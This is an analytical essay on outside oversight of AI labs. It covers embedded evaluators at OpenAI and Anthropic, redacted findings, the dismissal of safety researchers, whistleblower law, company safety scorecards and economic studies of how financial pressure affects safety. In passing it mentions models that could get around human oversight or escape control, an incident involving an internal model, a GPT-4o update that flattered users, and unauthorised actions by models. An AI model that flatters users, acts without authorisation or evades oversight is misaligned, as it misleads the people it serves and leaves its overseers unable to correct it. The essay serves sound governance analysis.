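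Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo Research could check the records it has access to for the gap, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but not repeat the story. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it also makes it hard to report facts that only employees know, such as why a manager ignored a warning.

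OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also argued in September that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, because attackers can read the report too. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company has broken its own rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

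Anthropic says some of its information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in the summer of 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they can take out of the building. These precautions would address the risk of theft without stopping evaluators from talking to engineers.

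### What METR saw and what it could publish

In its first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

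This is a safety argument if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Readers cannot tell which reason mattered more for any particular passage. By contrast, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the autumn, deeper access gave the public a better-informed verdict but less of the evidence behind it.

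METR corrected the impression Anthropic had given of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

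If the error in an estimate of 1.97 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the true value has a 44% chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. But "not yet" suggests more certainty than the private report contained.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR published the review. The disagreement evidently did not delay the launch, but this does not show that Anthropic ignored METR, which had called the risk from the July models low.

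Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

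METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on its friends. METR also secured about $71m in funding commitments in six months, so it should be able to hire more people. The concern about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and an evaluator that wants to return has a reason to be tactful.

Evaluators who have access must also decide what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check accounts against a recognised standard, whereas an embedded evaluator must rely much more on its own judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can debate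 it, which redaction prevents.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of mishandling sensitive information. The article appeared three days after the company confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

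Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR *was* his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

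OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the information or the violations.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document he isn't allowed to share. Neither the document nor the researchers' instructions are public, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted fairly. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punished people for raising concerns, but good evidence that working with an outside evaluator can be risky for an employee.

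OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts.

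The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. This could happen even if OpenAI was right. Suppose an employee would lose $2m in unvested shares if dismissed, and thinks there is a 1% chance that talking to an assessor will lead to dismissal. The expected cost of talking is $20,000. If the researchers' dismissals raise the employee's estimate to 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000. Clear written rules would reduce the fear. OpenAI's list of approved employees may reduce it for the people on the list, but it gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

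The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. When the company announced its scheme five weeks later, Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

### What employees can safely report

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. OpenAI dropped the terms and Altman apologised. The company released former employees from the agreement unless it had also promised not to disparage them. Those released can now criticise OpenAI publicly, but they still cannot publish confidential test results that might support their criticism.

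Both companies also have internal reporting channels. OpenAI has a policy on raising concerns and a hotline that takes anonymous reports. Under its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These policies cover more kinds of concerns than most laws do, but each company interprets its own policy and can change it.

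California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

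The act does not cover many of the people and problems in the earlier cases. It does not protect contractors, such as the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, or an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. The act would probably not have protected a tester who thought that the GPT-4o update would flatter lonely users into bad decisions, because the harm would be spread over many separate conversations.

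Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The act covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR is not on that list, so on a plain reading the act would not protect someone dismissed for giving it a confidential document without permission, even if the document revealed a serious danger. The act would protect the same person for sending the document to the attorney general, provided the danger was large enough.

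Federal law mostly protects whistleblowers who report financial wrongdoing. It covers people who report suspected securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and companies cannot use confidentiality agreements to stop them. Anthropic's listing makes this protection more useful to its staff, because a false statement about safety in a prospectus could mislead investors. But if the company has told investors the truth about a dangerous model, there is no fraud to report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would directly protect people who report dangers to public safety, including contractors.

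### What developers must disclose

California's act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the act does not require them to involve any. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

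The governance framework that OpenAI wrote partly for this act covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack make the coverage of internal models important, since customers cannot notice a problem with a model they have never used.

Other rules make outside checks compulsory. Charnock and colleagues note that developers who sign the European Union's code of practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. One of these rules is that developers must write and publish their own framework on catastrophic risk. If the audit mainly checks whether a developer has kept its own promises, a developer that promises less will pass more easily.

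### Whether any finding has changed a decision

Outside reviewers have changed how a company tests a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, it asked outsiders to review its estimate of the worst that a malicious user could make the models do. OpenAI changed its method in response to some of their recommendations, published its reasons for rejecting the others, and then released the models. METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 also identified weaknesses that the company could repair.

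As far as outsiders can tell, no embedded evaluator's finding has delayed or cancelled a launch. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But the embedded schemes are only weeks old, and most of OpenAI's assessors have published nothing from them yet.

No evaluator or whistleblower can block a release, but some can reach people who have that power. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a launch. The committee has lacked an independent source of information, so this may be the most useful term in the agreement. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators at Anthropic could take serious concerns to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trustees cannot order a delay. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to go to a government if a company's own bodies fail to act.

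Publicity can also work slowly. METR's November report led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI, according to NPR. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A lab could show that findings influence its decisions by stating, before an assessment begins, which results would make it postpone a launch.

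## Company scorecards and studies of other industries

The cases so far come from a few companies that journalists, courts and campaigners watch closely. Asking every company the same questions, including companies that rarely make the news, helps show whether commercial pressure usually weakens oversight. Several research groups have done this for AI developers. Researchers who study factories and nursing homes can also compare years of injury and death records with the owners' finances.

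### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

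Anthropic did best with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta received a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every company's lowest or joint-lowest grade was for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The index's reviewers noted that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

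The scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. If three experts graded each area and one of them raised a company from a C to a B in one area, its overall score would rise by about 0.06. Closing the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would take seven such changes, but one would be enough to move Alibaba Cloud (0.87) ahead of Z.ai (0.88), another Chinese company.

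The experts also relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, so a company with good but unpublished practices could look as bad as one with none. Two of the indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute had organised. Because the evidence stops in early June, the grades do not reflect OpenAI's August pause, its cancelled launch or the embedded evaluators.

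### What companies disclose about data workers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and measures only how much companies tell the public. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then challenge the results. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

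The index gives companies points for disclosing their practices, even bad ones, and no points for good practices they don't disclose. One indicator covers how a company pays the people who produce its training data, where they live and what protections they have. A company could earn that point by disclosing that it pays them $2 an hour and provides no counselling.

Even so, few companies have earned points on data labour. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two of ten companies earned the point for disclosing wages and one earned the point for labour protections. The average data labour score rose from 17% to 50% in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), largely because more companies reported using no outside workers. The 11 developers that did not report this averaged 36%. Stability AI was the only company that disclosed both using outside workers and what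 it paid them.

The 2025 edition includes data labour in a group of 12 indicators on how companies acquire data. OpenAI met one of the 12, Anthropic three, and Google and Meta four each. Unsurprisingly, given these scores, most of what the public knows about Sama's labellers, Google's raters and Project Lily comes from workers and journalists.

The average score across the whole index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues had made the test harder and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. But some of the decline was real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. OpenAI, for example, named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, notes that 74% of the companies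 contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four evaluated the models' risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its developer.

### Late and missing system cards

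Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card for it in August. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, according to Wan and colleagues.

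A late card does not prove that testing was late or poor, because the company may only have been slow to write up the results. But until the card appears, customers and outside researchers cannot question those results, and many people may already be using the model. Writing a card costs very little compared with training a model, so expense is unlikely to explain the delay. A launch date is a more plausible reason, although none of the four companies cited it.

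OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no new risks. But the company decides which models count as frontier models, and it has a reason to define the term narrowly. A company that publishes the required summary of a new frontier model's catastrophic risks three weeks late could now be breaking California law.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red teaming, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had met them. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

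The companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 scored zero. Another indicator was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, for instance by giving it authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection met it.

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was generous on other subjects. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight of them made no models that produced either. Wang and colleagues also did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so OpenAI might have met just as many indicators without making any promises.

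### OpenAI's computing pledge

A company's promise is easier to check when it includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

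The pledge's four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that safety research by other teams counts towards the pledged amount. The pledge also did not make clear how much the team should receive each year. It was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total.

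This is better evidence of a trade-off than a missing system card, because the researchers and the product teams needed the same scarce machines. OpenAI had publicly committed to giving the researchers computing power despite the expense but, if the reports are right, did not provide it. It is less clear what the company lost, because nobody can say what the team would have discovered with more computing power. OpenAI may also have concluded that other research was more useful.

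### Do the scores follow pressure, ownership or size?

The three comparisons measure different things, and some companies do well on one and poorly on another.

| Company | Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | White House commitments met, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 83% |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 67% |
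| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Not graded | 39 | 67% |
| IBM | Not graded | 95 | 53% |

The companies closest to the front of the race have the best scores on safety practices, the opposite of what we would expect if competition simply made companies careless. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, met 74% of the White House indicators on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But the leaders also have the most money and staff, which could hide any harm from competition. The commitments also suited them better, since some of the other signatories did not develop large models at all.

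Transparency scores follow a different pattern. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know how a model was made because they take on some of its risks when they build it into their own products. This fits Askell and colleagues' argument that companies have more reason to invest in safety when buyers can recognise it. IBM may also lose less by revealing its methods because it is not competing to build the most powerful model.

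Changes over time are more informative about competition than the rankings. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These explicit conditions are fairly good evidence of competitive pressure, but weaker pledges do not necessarily mean weaker tests.

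Being behind does not seem to have a consistent effect on a company's safety ranking. Between the last two editions of the Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, although both were trying to catch up with the leaders.

Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic and score lower on both indices. On transparency, the comparison between established technology companies and start-ups depends on how xAI is classified. The established companies average 46 and the start-ups 37 if xAI counts as a start-up, but 41 and 40 if it counts as established because it now includes the social network X.

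Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two companies in the Safety Index, are both public benefit corporations. But the index gives credit for a company's legal structure, so their grades are not independent proof that the structure works. xAI was also a public benefit corporation until it gave up the status in 2024. With so few companies, any of these patterns could easily be a coincidence.

Companies' published research also indicates their priorities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as medical errors, persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a financial reason to avoid research that could make their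 products look bad.

They may be right, but the figure for the universities was only 6%. Academics do not sell chatbots, so commercial motives cannot explain most of the neglect. A lack of data might explain some of it, since outside researchers can rarely see how people use these systems. Companies can, but a count of published papers would miss any research they keep private.

### Earnings targets, debt and workplace injuries

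Studies of ordinary workplaces come closer to measuring how financial pressure affects safety. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched injury records from individual American workplaces with the owners' profits. They focused on companies that exactly met or just beat stock-market analysts' profit forecasts, because managers who are about to miss a forecast have a strong reason to cut costs. Injury and illness rates at these companies were roughly 5% to 15% higher than at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably.

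The companies that beat their forecasts comfortably did not also have more injuries, as they should have if busy years were simply raising both profits and injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads at the companies that just reached their targets, and unusually low discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance. The study is correlational, since nobody assigned the targets at random, but the pattern is hard to explain without some effect of pressure.

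In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injuries rose with companies' debt and when cash flow fell, and declined when companies received extra cash. To test whether the link was causal, they used events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a temporary American tax break on profits brought home from abroad. Their evidence for a causal effect is therefore stronger than Caskey and Ozel's.

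They also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less, so skimping on safety seems to have cost even shareholders money. This suggests that some managers skimped because they needed cash immediately and the cost of the injuries came later, rather than as a clever trade-off at the public's expense.

### Private equity in nursing homes and factories

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and colleagues studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. The homes took in healthier patients after the firms bought them, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. Instead, the researchers used how far patients lived from different nursing homes to estimate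 what would have happened to similar patients elsewhere.

A study of nursing homes found that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients by about 11%, or about 111 deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. The homes also employed fewer nursing staff and complied less well with care standards. This is strong evidence that a change of owner can reduce human attention and lead to deaths.

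Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw found the opposite in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, published in 2021. After private equity firms bought American companies that had been listed on the stock market, injury rates at those companies' workplaces fell by roughly 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces, and the improvement lasted. This suggests that profit-seeking owners don't always weaken safety.

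The two results are compatible if private equity firms respond more strongly than other owners to their incentives. An injury stops production and can raise the employer's insurance costs, so an efficient owner has a reason to prevent it. In a nursing home, the government pays for much of the care and a frail patient may be unable to judge it or leave, so an owner can save money on nurses without losing much income. The companies in the buyout study also no longer faced the quarterly forecasts that Caskey and Ozel linked to injuries. Neither study tests the incentive explanation directly.

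### Pay, committees and auditors

One common proposal is to tie executives' pay to safety. The evidence that this works is correlational. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor reported in 2019 that large American companies that linked pay to social and environmental goals had lower emissions afterwards. But companies that adopt such goals may have intended to improve anyway, and emissions are much easier to measure than the risk of a rare accident.

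In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year and called it the company's best ever for safety, because its overall incident statistics had been good. A formula that counts incidents gives little weight to one disaster. An AI company that paid bonuses for few reported incidents might also discourage employees from reporting them.

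The evidence on board safety committees is also correlational, and there is less of it. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of American nonprofit hospital boards for a 2010 study and found that boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to have a quality committee. Good hospitals may simply be more likely to set one up. Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019 after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not fitted the bolts that held it in place. The committee may still have prevented other accidents.

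Companies can also employ internal auditors, who check other departments and report to the board. Matthew Ege found in 2015 that American companies with better internal audit departments were less likely to have misconduct by management. This is another correlation, and it mostly concerns financial misconduct, for which auditors have detailed standards. There is no similar evidence on whether internal auditors would catch a poorly tested AI model.

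An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides causal evidence about outside auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose a client. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

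OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own embedded evaluators, as the factories chose their auditors. There is no sign that METR or Apollo Research has falsified a result, but the experiment is a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose and pay evaluators. It tested several changes together, so it does not show which mattered most.

### Foundations and public benefit corporations

Foundations are the controlling owners of many large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Christa Børsting and Steen Thomsen reported in 2017 that foundation-owned Danish companies had better reputations, paid higher wages and kept their employees longer than other companies. The evidence is correlational, and none of these outcomes is a measure of product safety. The Danish foundations also usually own established businesses with steady profits, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit oversees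 a company that still needs to raise enormous sums. Anthropic's Trust holds no financial stake in Anthropic.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether public benefit status makes products safer. Companies choose the status themselves, so those that have it may differ from other companies in many ways. A useful study would follow similar companies before and after some of them changed status, using a measure of harm that all of them reported.

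### Resident bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and there is causal evidence that bank supervision in general reduces risk. In 1983 an American regulator moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of the office's examiners did not move. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2021 study that the savings banks supervised by that office then took more risks and failed more often. The move was unrelated to those banks' behavior, so it worked much like an experiment.

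This does not show that examiners do better when they are based permanently inside the bank. They may learn more, but they may also become too sympathetic to the people they see every day. Dozens of resident examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders at its London office lost about $6 billion. Bank examiners also have government authority, which METR lacks.

Occasional inspections can also work. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare them with similar workplaces the agency had not chosen. They reported in 2012 that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors could impose fines, so the result is stronger evidence for inspections backed by penalties than for advice.

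Publicising safety records may help too, even when they are already public. A 2010 American law made mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett found in 2017 that injuries at the affected mines fell by about 13% compared with other mines. This suggests that the AI scorecards could improve companies' behaviour if investors paid attention to them. But the mine owners had to report actual injuries and violations, while the scorecards mostly assess documents.

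### Applying the findings to AI labs

Researchers can detect a 10% rise in workplace injuries because injuries are common. A factory with 1,000 workers might have 40 a year, and there are thousands of factories. Serious AI incidents are much rarer. Suppose nine labs averaged one a year each, and researchers wanted to test whether labs under pressure had 10% more than the others. They would need about 3,500 incidents, or nearly 400 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

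They could instead count things that happen more often, such as failed tests, unauthorised actions by models or delays in fixing known faults. But companies would have to define and report these consistently, and a lab that looked harder for problems would find more of them. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. If a hospital uses a chatbot badly and a patient dies, the hospital and the chatbot's developer may both fail to record the death as their own.

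AI harms often fall on outsiders, which is a reason to expect a larger effect at AI labs than in factories. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings targets and injuries was stronger where unions were weaker and where insurance premiums depended less on a company's own injury claims. Companies seem to have taken more risks when injuries had fewer consequences for them. An AI developer may face even fewer consequences when its model gives a stranger dangerous advice. An AI lab also resembles a nursing home more than a factory in that many users cannot judge the quality of what they receive.

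Other differences suggest a smaller effect. The factories with more injuries were often short of cash, whereas a lab like Anthropic can afford another month of testing and worries more about the delay. None of these studies measures what happens when a rival is about to launch a better product, the pressure that Google's raters and OpenAI's testers described.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 lets researchers test one of the findings at an AI lab. Analysts now forecast its profits each quarter, as they do for the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study, and OpenAI may also list. Researchers could check whether either company shortens its tests, spends less on human reviewers or delays its system cards in quarters when it only just meets its forecast. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes and could ignore the forecasts, although employees who own shares may still care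 about them. The companies would need to publish how long each test lasted and how many hours people spent on it, which they do not do consistently now.
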